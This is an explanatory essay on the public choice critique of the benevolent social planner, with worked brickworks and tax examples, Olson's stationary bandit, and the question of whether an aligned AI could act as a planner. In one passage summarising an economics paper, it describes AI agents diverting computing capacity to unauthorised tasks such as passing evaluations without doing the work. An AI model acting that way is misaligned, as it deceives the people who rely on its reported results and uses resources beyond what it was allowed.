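# The public choice critique of the benevolent social planner, and whether an aligned AI could be such a planner

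## What the benevolent planner is, and what the critique asks of it

The benevolent social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses policy for a whole society and wants only its welfare. Economists work out which policy would be best by asking what the planner would choose, then recommend that choice to a government. Public choice uses the tools of economics to study politics, and treats voters, politicians and officials as people pursuing aims of their own. Its founders objected that real governments do not resemble the planner and can do harm by following advice written for it. The dispute now extends to AI systems that might set policy, since they might lack some of the failings that the critics found in human rulers.

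### The planner's problem

The benevolent planner is a concept from welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies which policies would promote a society's welfare, given some ethical standard. Much of the field starts from market failure, in which people trading freely in their own interest reach a worse result for society than they could have. A common cause is harm to someone outside the trade. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the Cambridge economist Pigou described how factory smoke in a large town damages buildings and vegetables, creates extra washing and cleaning, and makes more artificial light necessary. The factory owner pays for none of this. Pigou proposed that the state correct such failures by taxing activities that harm third parties and paying bounties for activities that help them.

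Suppose several competing brickworks surround a town. A load of bricks costs £40 to make, and competition keeps the price at £40. The smoke from each load does £20 of damage to the neighbours. When builders buy Q thousand loads a year, the last load is worth 100 − Q pounds to them. With no policy, they buy until the last load is worth its price, so 100 − Q = 40 and Q = 60. That last load is worth £40 to its buyer but costs the town £60, including the smoke damage.

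A planner would count everything. Welfare is the value of the bricks to the builders, less the cost of making them, less the smoke damage:

W = (100Q − Q²/2) − 40Q − 20Q = 40Q − Q²/2, in thousands of pounds.

This is largest at Q = 40. The planner can reach that point with a tax of £20 a load, equal to the harm. Builders then face a price of £60 and stop at 40,000 loads. The table gives the result for that tax and for three others.

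| Tax per load | Loads sold | Net gain to builders | Tax revenue | Smoke damage | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 60,000 | £1,800,000 | £0 | £1,200,000 | £600,000 |
| £20 | 40,000 | £800,000 | £800,000 | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| £30 | 30,000 | £450,000 | £900,000 | £600,000 | £750,000 |
| £50 | 10,000 | £50,000 | £500,000 | £200,000 | £350,000 |

Economists call this kind of exercise the planner's problem. The planner chooses the policy that maximises social welfare, subject to the limits of resources, technology and information. The planner knows every number in the brickworks case, but in more elaborate versions cannot see some of them, such as how much each person can earn, and has to choose rules that give people no reason to hide the truth.

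### What the planner maximises

The last column of the table adds up pounds regardless of whose they are. A planner has to choose whether to count them this way before any calculation can start. A social welfare function is a rule that combines the well-being of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes for society. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Pattanaik explains in *Social Welfare Function* that their function gives each possible state of society one number, and that the form Samuelson used most is W = F(U¹, …, Uⁿ), where each U is one person's well-being. Both men said that the shape of F depends on value judgements.

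The brickworks example shows how much depends on the shape. The £20 tax costs the builders £1,000,000 a year, brings the treasury £800,000 and spares the neighbours £400,000 of damage. If every pound counts equally, that is a net gain of £200,000. But suppose the builders are poor, and someone judges that each pound they lose matters as much as £1.25 in other hands, a weight that economics does not supply. Their loss then counts as £1,250,000, and the tax lowers welfare unless the treasury gives enough of the money back to them.

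For this reason, *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) calls the original function useless for making policy decisions. The function had to respect the preferences people share, but its form was otherwise left open. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible".

If society tries to choose its own function by majority vote, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three residents are choosing between no tax on the brickworks, a tax, and a ban. A builder prefers no tax to a tax and a tax to a ban. A neighbour prefers a tax to a ban and a ban to no tax. A third resident wants a ban most and a tax least, because a tax would let the state profit from smoke. Two of the three then prefer no tax to a tax, two prefer a tax to a ban, and two prefer a ban to no tax.

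Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. With three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into one consistent social ranking can meet all four of these conditions. The rule must work whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must place it higher. The social ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No one person's preferences may always prevail.

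Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Arrow's theorem does not apply to the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function, though many economists thought it had ruled the function out. Arrow's conditions link a society's ranking under one set of individual preferences to its ranking under another, and the definition of a Bergson–Samuelson function requires no such link. In their account, Samuelson confused the matter by praising the condition that creates the link, which is that society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Fleurbaey and Mongin also build on a sketch of Samuelson's to construct a function that works. It takes a fixed reference bundle of goods and finds, for each person, the fraction of that bundle they would like exactly as much as what they now have. Society's score is the lowest of these fractions. The function uses only each person's own preferences,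 and it makes nobody a dictator. Pattanaik adds that results like Arrow's often no longer hold once the rule may compare one person's gains with another's, which Arrow's conditions exclude.

So a coherent objective is possible, but a function based only on the worst-placed person rests on an ethical view that many people reject, as does one that adds up pounds. Pattanaik points out that "social welfare" can mean either one individual's judgement of what is good for society or the result of a fair procedure for reconciling many people's opinions. Bergson meant the first and Arrow the second. A planner who maximises the first and presents it as the second has left out the procedure for reconciling people's opinions.

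### Where the planner came from, and who objected

Pigou made the case for corrective taxes, and Bergson and Samuelson supplied the social welfare function for the planner to maximise. In *Make Economics Policy-Relevant*, Holcombe traces the habit of reasoning from a planner through several other works, including Frank Ramsey's 1928 calculation of the best rate of national saving and Abba Lerner's 1944 book, in which Lerner derived the conditions for the best use of resources and then told governments to bring them about. Milton Friedman complained in 1947 that much of Lerner's programme was only "an admonition to the state that it behave correctly and intelligently".

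Pigou himself was more careful than this. He wrote that a market failure makes only a prima facie case for intervention, because no public authority will reach the ideal or even seek it wholeheartedly. He attributed this to ignorance, pressure from organised sections of the electorate, and corruption. As a remedy, he put his hopes in expert commissions, whose members a government could choose for their fitness, appoint for long periods and shield from electoral pressure. One of his examples was the federal commission that controlled American railways.

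The objectors also wanted to model the authority itself. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had argued in 1896 that public spending and the taxes to pay for it are justified only if the people concerned agree to them unanimously or nearly so, which means a ruler could not decide on their behalf. James Buchanan came across Wicksell's essay at Chicago and translated it. In 1962 he and Gordon Tullock published *The Calculus of Consent*, a founding text of public choice. Its chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus* starts by assuming that the average person acts on the same scale of values in politics as in the market. According to the book, earlier theorists had mostly assumed that people in politics seek the common good.

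Tullock put the idea more plainly in a 1987 dictionary entry, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces. He wrote that we do not expect businessmen to spend much of their time on the public interest, and that public choice applies the same view to government officials. Econlib, an online economics library, describes the older view as one in which benevolent public servants faithfully carry out the will of the people. Also in 1987, Buchanan asked economists to stop giving advice "as if they were employed by a benevolent despot".

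### The five premises

Holcombe sums up the critique by saying that government is not omniscient, benevolent, or a dictator. The list below is this report's own. It splits Holcombe's point about dictators in two, because disagreement over aims and pressure from lobbies are different problems. It also adds keeping promises, which even an omniscient and benevolent dictator can fail to do.

1. An agreed objective. There is one social welfare function that the society accepts as the thing to maximise. In the brickworks case, people accept some weight for a builder's pound against a neighbour's.

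2. The motive to pursue it. Whoever sets policy wants that welfare and nothing else. A treasury that cared only for revenue would charge £30 a load, which raises £100,000 more than the best tax and costs the town £50,000 of welfare.

3. Enough knowledge. The planner knows the costs, the harm and how people will respond. Holcombe stresses that nobody can observe the size of an external cost such as smoke damage. If an honest planner put it at £50 and taxed accordingly, welfare would fall to £350,000, well below the £600,000 that the town had with no tax at all.

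4. The power to keep promises. Suppose the planner promises a patent to whoever invents a smokeless kiln. Once the kiln exists, the town does best if every brickworks may copy it at once, so a planner who cares only for the town's welfare has a reason to go back on the promise. Inventors who foresee this may never start.

5. Freedom from control by interested parties. The builders lose £1,000,000 a year from the tax and could gain by spending almost that much to defeat it. The neighbours' £400,000 is scattered over a whole town. Dictators do not escape this, as Holcombe notes, since they have to reward the people who keep them in power.

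A reader can apply the list by first finding the planner in an argument and then asking which of the five premises the argument depends on. Authors rarely say that they are assuming a planner. The usual sign is a sentence such as "the government should set the tax equal to the harm", with no account of who in the government would set it or why they would choose that figure. Few arguments need all five premises. An economist who says that a £20 tax would raise the town's welfare is using the planner as a benchmark and needs only the premises about its objective and its knowledge. Someone who proposes an agency with the discretion to set the tax every year needs all five.

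Each premise the argument needs is then tested with a model of what happens if it fails and evidence on whether it does. The size of a failure matters as much as whether it happens. In the table, the treasury that wants only revenue still leaves the town £150,000 better off than it would be with no tax. The well-meaning treasury that misjudges the smoke leaves it £250,000 worse off, so ranking the two by motive alone would put them in the wrong order.

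The last step is to compare the likely result with other arrangements the town could actually have, such as leaving the works alone, fixing the tax in a statute or letting neighbours sue. Pigou had already warned against comparing real markets with the best adjustment that economists "in their studies can imagine". The warning applies to critics of government too. Rejecting the tax because it will miss the full £800,000 is an example of what Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy, the rejection of a real institution because it falls short of an unavailable ideal.

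### Why an AI planner reopens the question

An AI planner is an AI system that sets public policy itself, for example by fixing the brick tax each year or dividing a housing budget between districts. A system that only advises a minister is not an AI planner, because the minister's own aims and the people who lobby the minister can still affect the policy. The distinction can blur in practice if a minister signs whatever the system proposes.

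Much of the public choice critique draws on facts about people in office. Holcombe's evidence against benevolence is that politicians favour benefits that arrive before the next election and officials try to enlarge their budgets. An AI system need not stand for election or seek a larger department, and it could process far more data than a ministry's staff can read. Suppose its developers had also aligned it, so that it pursued the aims intended by its principals (the people it acts for). If those people wanted the general welfare, the system would pursue it, and the critics would lose the objection they have pressed hardest.

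The other premises are harder to guarantee by design. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a builder's pound. The smoke damage would be no easier to observe directly, though better data might narrow the estimate. The builders would still have £1,000,000 a year at stake, and so a reason to court whoever writes the system's objective or has the authority to change it. Pigou's commissions are the closest precedent. He also hoped that decision-makers chosen for competence and kept away from elections would avoid the faults of town councils, and we can test that hope against the long record of the railway commission he admired.

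## Is the planner a yardstick or a description of government?

Economists use the benevolent planner in two ways. As a yardstick, the planner's choice is the best available result, and economists measure how far real outcomes fall short of it. As a description, the planner stands in for the government, and economists expect a government with the planner's powers to make the planner's choices. Someone who says the town will gain £200,000 by giving its treasury the power to tax bricks is using the planner as a description, because the gain depends on how the treasury uses that power.

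### How economists slide from one to the other

The slide from yardstick to description usually takes three steps. An economist derives the conditions for the best use of resources, shows that a market fails to meet them, and recommends that government bring them about. The first two steps contain no claim about government, so they cannot support the third. Geoffrey Brennan, writing for the Australian think tank the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), recalls that Buchanan saw from the start of his career that a market's failure to capture some gain does not show that a government can capture it.

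Holcombe finds the slide from yardstick to description in Paul Samuelson's 1954 article on public goods, which are goods such as street lighting that one person can use without leaving less for others. Samuelson derived the condition for the best quantity of such a good but did not analyse how a government would succeed in supplying it, yet he called the article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". Holcombe concludes that it could be a theory of public spending only if government were an omniscient benevolent dictator. This complaint fits the title better than the article, since Samuelson also wrote that the solution "exists" and that the problem is how to "find" it. Later readers go wrong if they forget this caveat and take the condition as an account of what a government would buy.

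A reader can check whether an argument has slid from using the planner as a yardstick to using it as a description of government by replacing the planner with a named office-holder who has the same legal powers, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion that the town does better with 40,000 loads of bricks than with 60,000 still follows, because it compares two outcomes regardless of who brings them about. The conclusion that the council should be free to set the brick tax each year does not follow until someone explains why the council would choose £20 over the £30 that raises more money.

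### Wicksell's method and Buchanan's two complaints

Wicksell objected to the planner before economists had expressed it mathematically. In a passage that Cafe Hayek reproduces, he called it a "blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that does not further their interests. His remedy was to require a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote. *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), the English edition of his 1896 essay, describes this more as a method for achieving whatever justice is attainable than as a new principle.

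The brickworks example shows how the method could replace a planner. Suppose the town levies the £20 tax, the treasury returns all £800,000 of revenue to the builders in fixed sums, and the neighbours pay them another £300,000. The builders lose £1,000,000 from the tax but receive £1,100,000, and the neighbours pay £300,000 to avoid £400,000 of smoke damage. Both groups end up £100,000 ahead, so both can vote for the package. A £50 tax would lower the town's total welfare, so no package of payments could win everyone's vote for it. Nobody has to measure the smoke damage from outside, because each neighbour decides whether cleaner air is worth the payment.

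One drawback of this method is that the neighbours have to pay people whose bricks dirty their walls, because a unanimous vote protects whatever position each person starts from. Another is that a single builder could refuse to agree until the others offered more, which is a good reason to settle for near-unanimity.

Buchanan took up the objection in a 1949 paper, "The Pure Theory of Government Finance". The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) quotes his verdict that maximising social utility offers "little or no direct guidance to governmental fiscal authorities". The book contrasts his individualistic view of collective choice with an "organismic" one. On the organismic view, the state is like a single being with its own welfare. On the individualistic view, only a society's members have aims, and a government's choices have to come from those aims.

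In his *Banquet speech* (1986), given after he won that year's Nobel prize, Buchanan credited Wicksell with identifying a contradiction in treating individuals as the source of all value and then judging the economy by a standard that does not come from them. In his Nobel lecture, excerpted on Cafe Hayek, he criticised economists who propose reforms "independently of any revelation of individuals' preferences through the political process".

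Buchanan was therefore making two complaints. He thought that economists were wrong about how governments behave, and that they had no authority to choose the standard for judging a society. Treating the planner as only a benchmark answers the complaint about behaviour but not the one about authority, because someone still chose the benchmark's social welfare function.

### The benchmark reply

The reply comes most naturally from optimal tax theory, which looks for the taxes that raise a given sum with the least loss of welfare. Frank Ramsey posed the problem in 1927 for taxes on goods. His answer, for small taxes, was to set rates that reduce purchases of every good by the same proportion. When demand for one good does not depend on the price of another, this means higher rates on goods whose buyers respond little to price.

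James Mirrlees extended the approach to income tax in 1971. His planner wants to redistribute from people with high earning ability to people with low ability, but can see only what each person earns. If the tax on high earnings is too steep, able people work less and earn what the less able earn. The best tax schedule balances the gain from redistribution against the work it discourages. Mirrlees dropped the assumption that the planner knows everything but kept the assumption that it means well.

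Ramsey and Mirrlees needed only a standard for judging taxes, so they did not have to believe that finance ministers behave this way. Their critics need a standard too, because they cannot call a tax wasteful without some measure of waste. But this defence covers only rankings of outcomes, which hold whoever governs. Economists who use optimal tax theory to recommend a tax base (the set of things that a government may tax) are ranking powers, and that ranking depends on what the government will do with them.

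### Which goods should a government be able to tax?

*The Power to Tax* (Brennan and Buchanan 2018, first published in 1980) made this the centre of its case. In his foreword, Brennan separates "benevolent despot" into two assumptions, that politics places no constraint on tax policy (the despot) and that policymakers want only to do good (the benevolence). Earlier public choice writers had usually rejected both, but Brennan and Buchanan kept the first and replaced the second. Their Leviathan model describes a government that raises as much revenue as the rules allow, just as a monopolist charges whatever price brings the most profit.

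Suppose two goods cost nothing to produce. If a good is taxed at t pounds per unit, people buy 100 − t units of it, so the tax raises t(100 − t) pounds. Without the tax, they would have bought t more units. Those units would have been worth half the tax to them on average, and the government collects nothing on them, so the welfare loss is t²/2 for each good. The government needs to raise £2,500.

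A benevolent planner who is allowed to tax both goods needs £1,250 from each. Solving t(100 − t) = 1,250 gives a tax of about £14.60 and a combined loss of about £214. With only one taxable good, raising the full £2,500 takes a £50 tax, and the loss is £1,250. The planner therefore recommends taxing both goods, which matches economists' usual advice to keep the tax base broad.

A Leviathan ignores the £2,500 target. Revenue from each good peaks at a tax of £50, so it charges £50 on everything it may tax.

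| Who sets the tax | Taxable goods | Tax on each | Revenue | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent planner | Two | £14.60 | £2,500 | £214 |
| Benevolent planner | One | £50 | £2,500 | £1,250 |
| Leviathan | Two | £50 | £5,000 | £2,500 |
| Leviathan | One | £50 | £2,500 | £1,250 |

Someone who expects a planner should allow taxes on both goods, while someone who expects a Leviathan should allow a tax on only one. Both rulers do the same thing when only one good is taxable, so a town that sets this limit does not have to guess which ruler it will get. If the ruler turns out to be benevolent, however, the limit causes an extra loss of £1,036.

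The loss caused by the Leviathan's taxes is half its revenue in both cases. Brennan and Buchanan prove that this holds for any good with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs in their chapter *The Taxation of Commodities*, available on Econlib. Moving from one taxable good to two brings a Leviathan another £2,500 but costs taxpayers £3,750, counting the tax they pay and the purchases they give up. The broader base is worth having only if taxpayers value each extra pound of revenue at £1.50 or more. If the government wastes half of what it collects, each pound that reaches public services has to be worth at least £3.

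Ramsey's rule for choosing tax rates runs into the same difficulty. Suppose people buy only 60 − t units of the second good, so a given tax cuts its sales by a larger proportion than it cuts sales of the first. A planner raising £2,500 would charge about £24.30 on the first good and £14.60 on the second. A law requiring one rate for both goods would slightly raise the loss under the planner, but would lower both the revenue and the loss under a Leviathan.

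| Rule on rates | Planner's loss in raising £2,500 | Leviathan's revenue | Leviathan's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rate for each good | £401 | £3,400 | £1,700 |
| One rate for both goods | £453 | £3,200 | £1,600 |

Brennan and Buchanan concluded that, in their model, optimal tax theory amounts to instructions for a monopolist, because the rates that do the least harm for a given revenue are also the ones that let a government extract the most. Holcombe adds that Ramsey's rule requires a government to know how strongly demand responds to price, which nobody can observe directly. He argues that a political process for estimating it would probably produce worse results than a single flat rate.

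### How far the reversal reaches

The reversal depends partly on how likely a Leviathan is. If extra revenue is worth nothing to taxpayers, taxing both goods costs them £2,714 under a planner and £7,500 under a Leviathan, while taxing one good costs £3,750 either way. The narrow base then has the lower expected cost once the chance of a Leviathan passes about 22%. If taxpayers value extra revenue at face value, only the welfare losses count, and the threshold rises to about 45%. A reader who thinks revenue-maximising governments are rare can accept the model and still prefer the broad base.

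It also depends on which rules are possible. If the town's constitution capped both taxes at £14.60, a Leviathan would raise about £2,500 and do only £214 of damage, which beats the narrow base easily. Brennan and Buchanan rule this out by assuming that nobody can fix the rate for each good in advance. Demand changes, and a cap that suits one decade may not suit the next. But the narrow base has the same weakness. It works in the example because the maximum revenue from one good happens to equal what the government needs, and whoever writes the constitution would have to foresee that too.

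Brennan and Buchanan found an exception to their own advice. Suppose a Leviathan could tax one good at a falling rate, starting just under £100 on the first unit and reaching zero on the hundredth. It would collect £5,000, and because people would still buy all 100 units, there would be no welfare loss. Taxing two goods at £50 each would raise the same amount but cost taxpayers £7,500. Taxpayers who want plenty of public services might prefer the falling rate to a £50 tax on one good. In practice, people could get around the falling rate by buying in bulk and reselling.

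Critics called the Leviathan an implausible picture of politics. Brennan replied that the criticism was ironic coming from public finance economists, whose own models contain no politics. This is a good reply to people who treat the planner as a description, but it isn't a reason to believe in a Leviathan. The book's preface offers two defences. One is that the model had become more plausible in an "era of apparently uncontrollable budgets". That is weak evidence, because budgets also grow when voters want more services. The other is that even readers who reject the model may want its rules as protection against the worst outcome. On that view, the Leviathan is also a yardstick, for how bad things could get.

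The distinction matters because Buchanan's general argument did not need a Leviathan. In a passage of his Nobel lecture that Cafe Hayek (2017) quotes, he assumed only that people place some positive value on their own economic interest. The two-good example also leaves out time, which Brennan and Buchanan take up in later chapters of the book. A ruler who expects to stay in power, such as the stationary bandit in Mancur Olson's theory, has a reason to protect the economy he taxes.

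### Models that put a self-interested ruler into the planner's problem

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Mikhail Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski combined the two traditions in a series of papers between 2008 and 2011. They kept the tax problems of Ramsey and Mirrlees but gave the revenue to politicians who want to consume it and cannot commit to a policy. Citizens can remove a politician who takes too much. The best arrangement therefore has to raise money with little damage and leave politicians enough future income to make good behaviour worthwhile.

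A simplified version with the original two goods, each with demand of 100 − t, shows how this works. A ruler who seizes the maximum gets £5,000 once and then loses office. A ruler who behaves raises the £2,500 the town needs each year, plus a reward to keep. If the ruler values a pound next year at 90p today, a reward of £500 a year is worth £5,000 in total, just enough to match the gain from seizing the maximum. The town then has to raise £3,000 a year, which requires a tax of about £18.40 on each good and causes a loss of £338, compared with £214 under a benevolent planner. If the ruler values next year's pound at only 50p, the reward has to be £2,500 a year, and the town is no better off than under a Leviathan.

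In their fuller models, citizens can postpone much of the ruler's reward, and patience matters even more. The extra distortions from politics fade in the long run if rulers care about the future as much as citizens do, but persist if rulers are less patient. These results support the benchmark reply better than Ramsey or Mirrlees could, because they give conditions under which a self-interested government ends up close to the planner's policy. But they are theorems, so an economist who applies them to a particular government still needs evidence that its rulers are patient and that its citizens can remove them.

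### Planners in the economics of AI

Economists who study AI still use the benevolent planner, and two papers from 2026 use it quite differently. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to a task their owners did not authorise, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work. The more capacity they divert, the greater the chance of a loss that hits every firm. Each investor ignores the effect of its own capacity on that shared risk.

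Pinter asks whether "the government" could raise welfare by curbing investment in AI, but answers with what a social planner would do, which is the substitution Holcombe warns about. His planner, however, can change only how much capacity firms install, and the AI agents still divide that capacity as they like. With one sector, a small coordinated cut in capacity raises welfare under conditions Pinter sets out. With two sectors, he constructs an example in which the planner should expand capacity, and in which a small charge on capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other.

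Pinter's planner is mostly a yardstick. He compares outcomes and concludes that policymakers need to consider how a charge in one sector changes incentives in the other. His results also give a reason for caution about going further, because a regulator who charged the wrong sector, by mistake or because the other sector lobbied harder, would make people worse off than no charge at all. Justifying a charge in practice would require evidence about which sector to charge, and Pinter's numerical example does not provide that evidence.

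*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) comes closer to using the planner as a description of government. It models people who rely on AI for reasoning that they could not do or check themselves. The unchecked work builds up like a debt, and the whole economy suffers when AI systems fail. Meng shows that people left to themselves use more AI than a "benevolent social planner" would choose for them. The remedy is a three-part tax that covers the added risk of a general crisis, the loss of shared ability to check AI output, and the pressure that each person's AI use puts on others to keep up.

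As a benchmark, this identifies three costs that individuals would ignore. Meng then says the tax formula suggests "several implementable policies", including a levy tied to total AI use, professional exams taken without AI, and limits on the market share of AI models. Neither the planner's problem nor the list of policies describes the body that would set the levy.

That gap affects the result because the best tax in the model rises during quiet periods, when debt is building up. People in the model cannot see the true risk of a crisis, and they fear one less with each year that passes without it. An elected government whose voters felt this way would meet the most resistance in the years when the tax ought to rise. A treasury that wanted revenue might be glad to raise it, but would have no reason to stop at Meng's figure. Meng compares the policy to the extra capital that regulators make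 banks hold in good times, so the record of how regulators have set those requirements would be a natural place to look for evidence that a government could carry out such a policy.

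## What a self-interested ruler would do instead: the stationary bandit

A second way to check an argument that relies on a planner is to measure how much worse the result would be under a ruler who wants only revenue. The Leviathan model did this only for taxes. The economist Mancur Olson also asked how much such a ruler would spend on public services, and how the ruler's choices would change with the length of time he expected to rule.

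### Roving and stationary bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) begins with a puzzle from China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people there seem to have preferred Feng to the bandits, although he took from them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

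Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect such raids produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down, whom Olson called a stationary bandit, can keep other thieves out and take a regular share instead. His victims know that they will keep the rest, so they plant, build and save, and he ends up with more than he could have got by looting. He also gains by forbidding murder, which would leave him fewer people to tax, and by paying for roads or courts that raise taxable income enough to cover their cost.

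Olson thought most governments of large societies began as stationary bandits. In a band of a few families, each family gains enough from peace to help keep it voluntarily. In a society of a million, each person gives up all of what they contribute and gets about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anyone contributes.

The stationary bandit's restraint comes from what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total output large enough that harming the society harms the stakeholder. Its size is the share of any extra national income that the ruler receives. A ruler who receives a third will pay for a public service as long as the last pound spent on it raises national income by at least £3.

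None of this makes the ruler kind. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. An Italian villager had argued that a king looks after his country the way a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. Olson answered that an autocrat is more like someone who owns every house and all other wealth, including people's labour, and can charge a monopolist's rent on all of it.

### How much an autocrat takes, and how much a majority takes

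Suppose that a country's people earn £100 million a year when there is no tax, and that each percentage point of tax cuts their income by £1 million. At a tax rate t, they earn £100 million × (1 − t), and the ruler collects t times that amount. An autocrat who lives off taxes chooses the rate that maximises revenue, which is 50%. People then earn £50 million, and the ruler collects £25 million of it.

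A ruling majority might be just as selfish, but its members also earn money in the market. McGuire and Olson proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. Cutting a 50% tax slightly leaves revenue almost unchanged, because people earn more. The autocrat gains nothing from the cut, but the majority gains because its own members earn more.

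To find the majority's best rate, let F be its share of market income. Its members keep a share F(1 − t) of national income as earnings after tax, and they take a share t as revenue. In total they receive

[F(1 − t) + t] × 100(1 − t),

which is largest when t = (1 − 2F) / (2 − 2F). A majority that earns a quarter of market income therefore sets a tax of one third. One that earns half or more sets no tax for redistribution at all.

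| Who sets the tax | Tax rate | National income | Rulers receive | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 50% | £50.0m | £25.0m | £25.0m |
| Majority earning 25% | 33.3% | £66.7m | £33.3m | £33.3m |
| Majority earning 40% | 16.7% | £83.3m | £41.7m | £41.7m |
| Majority earning 50% | 0% | £100.0m | £50.0m | £50.0m |

In every row the rulers end up with half of the national income. A majority that already earns half has nothing to gain by taxing the others. A planner who counted every pound equally would also choose no tax, since there are no public services to pay for yet. By this measure, the autocrat costs the country half its income. The autocrat is still a great improvement on roving bandits if they would have left people with only £10 million.

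In these figures, the income that a tax destroys is a pure loss, but people who work less because of the tax gain free time. If the whole fall in income came from shorter hours and the majority valued its members' free time as well as their money, its best tax rate would be (1 − F) / (2 − F), which is 43% for a majority earning a quarter of income and 33% for one earning half. The majority would still take less than the autocrat, but only a majority that earned all the income would take nothing. The comparison between rulers therefore depends less on how free time is counted than does the finding that some majorities do not redistribute at all.

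The autocrat also provides fewer public services than the planner would. Suppose he can pay for three projects, each costing £5 million a year. At his tax rate, a police force would raise national income by £30 million, a road by £12 million and drains by £8 million. He receives half of any increase, which gives him £15 million, £6 million and £4 million. He therefore pays for the police and the road but not the drains, although the drains would add more to national income than they cost.

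The majority that earns a quarter of income also receives half of any increase. But its tax is lower, so people keep more of what they earn, and if projects raise income in proportion to what people keep, the drains now add about £10.7 million. The majority's half covers the cost, so it builds them. McGuire and Olson call a majority "super-encompassing" when it earns so much of the market income that it redistributes nothing. If such a majority earned three quarters of all income, it would pay three quarters of the cost of any project and receive three quarters of the benefit, so it would want every project worth having, as a planner would.

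By the same arithmetic, Olson has reason to worry about democracies with many small parties or strong lobbies. A group that earns 1% of national income keeps seeking transfers until the last pound it gains costs the country £100.

Dourado, in *An Olsonian puzzle*, objects that real democracies do not have smaller governments. In data from 162 countries, the more democratic ones had larger public sectors, even after he controlled for income per person. At an average level of wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5% of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5%. This is a problem for the simple prediction that autocrats tax more. It is weaker evidence about redistribution, because public spending also includes schools, roads and other services, which a majority should supply more generously under the theory. Autocrats may also take wealth through state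 companies or bribes that do not appear in budgets. And Olson did not claim that every democracy redistributes less, since narrow interests may run it. Dourado's figures are therefore evidence against treating the 50% autocrat as a description of existing dictatorships, but they do not measure the surplus that a ruler keeps for himself.

### Why a short horizon brings back confiscation

The stationary bandit restrains himself for the sake of future revenue, so his restraint lasts only as long as he expects to collect it. Suppose a mill is worth £100,000 and earns £20,000 a year, of which the ruler takes half in tax. If he expects to rule for 30 years, he will collect £300,000 from the mill, so he gains more by leaving it alone. If he expects to fall in five years, he will collect only £50,000, so he gains more by seizing it. A ruler who values future revenue less than present revenue will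 seize the mill even if he expects to rule for somewhat longer than the ten years it takes to collect £100,000 in tax.

Olson applies the same reasoning to repudiating debts and to printing money that will cause inflation later. A ruler who has no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit, even if he stays in one place. War can also shorten a ruler's horizon, because he may lose a territory while keeping his throne elsewhere. A ruler looks further ahead if he expects to live long or values his heirs' income. Subjects therefore had a selfish reason to wish the king a long life and to put up with hereditary succession, despite the small chance that the king's son was the best person for the job.

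Even a patient autocrat has trouble convincing people that he is patient, because no court in the country can hold him to his word. As a result, people invest less than they would if they trusted him.

### Evidence from eastern Congo

Olson supported his theory with historical examples, but states usually formed before anyone kept statistics. Eastern Congo offers something closer to a test, because the central government lost control of large areas and armed groups began to tax and police them. For *On the Origins of the State* (2018), Sánchez de la Sierra sent surveyors to 239 villages with 411 mining sites. They spent a week in each village, interviewing households and working with elders and miners to reconstruct its history year by year back to 1995.

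Two changes in world prices made the test possible. In 2000 the release of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore needed to make it. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram and collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for somewhere safe to put their money. Porters carry coltan from the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can stop them on the road and tax the load. A gold miner might find between a tenth of a gram and ten grams in a day, and can hide it.

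Coltan and gold drew armed groups to different places, as we would expect if rulers settle where they can collect revenue. When the American price of coltan doubled, an index of taxation, armed control and protection at coltan mines rose by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely an outcome normally varies). When the price of gold doubled, armed groups moved into the villages where miners' families spent the money, and an index of control and protection there rose by 0.33 standard deviations. They also began to charge miners for permits to work. The coltan effect appeared mainly near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out. Congolese armed groups had little influence over American prices, so their behaviour is unlikely to have caused the price changes.

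The transition was violent, and the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. The theory implies that a stationary bandit eventually provides protection, but not that the transition will be peaceful.

Sánchez de la Sierra also measured whether villagers gained, using a welfare index based on cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive there) and people moving into the village. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher in years when a local or regional militia controlled the village than when no group did, and 0.32 higher under members of the Congolese army who were running private protection rackets. Groups tied to foreign interests brought no gain. Because armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper, he also estimated the effects using a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to leave. With this method, he estimated the benefit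 of militia control at 0.71 standard deviations and again found no reliable benefit from the foreign-linked groups.

The evidence has weaknesses. Villagers were recalling events from up to about 20 years earlier, although the surveyors checked their accounts against household interviews. For the peace agreement, Sánchez de la Sierra chose the years in which it most affected whether groups left, so choosing other years could change the estimate.

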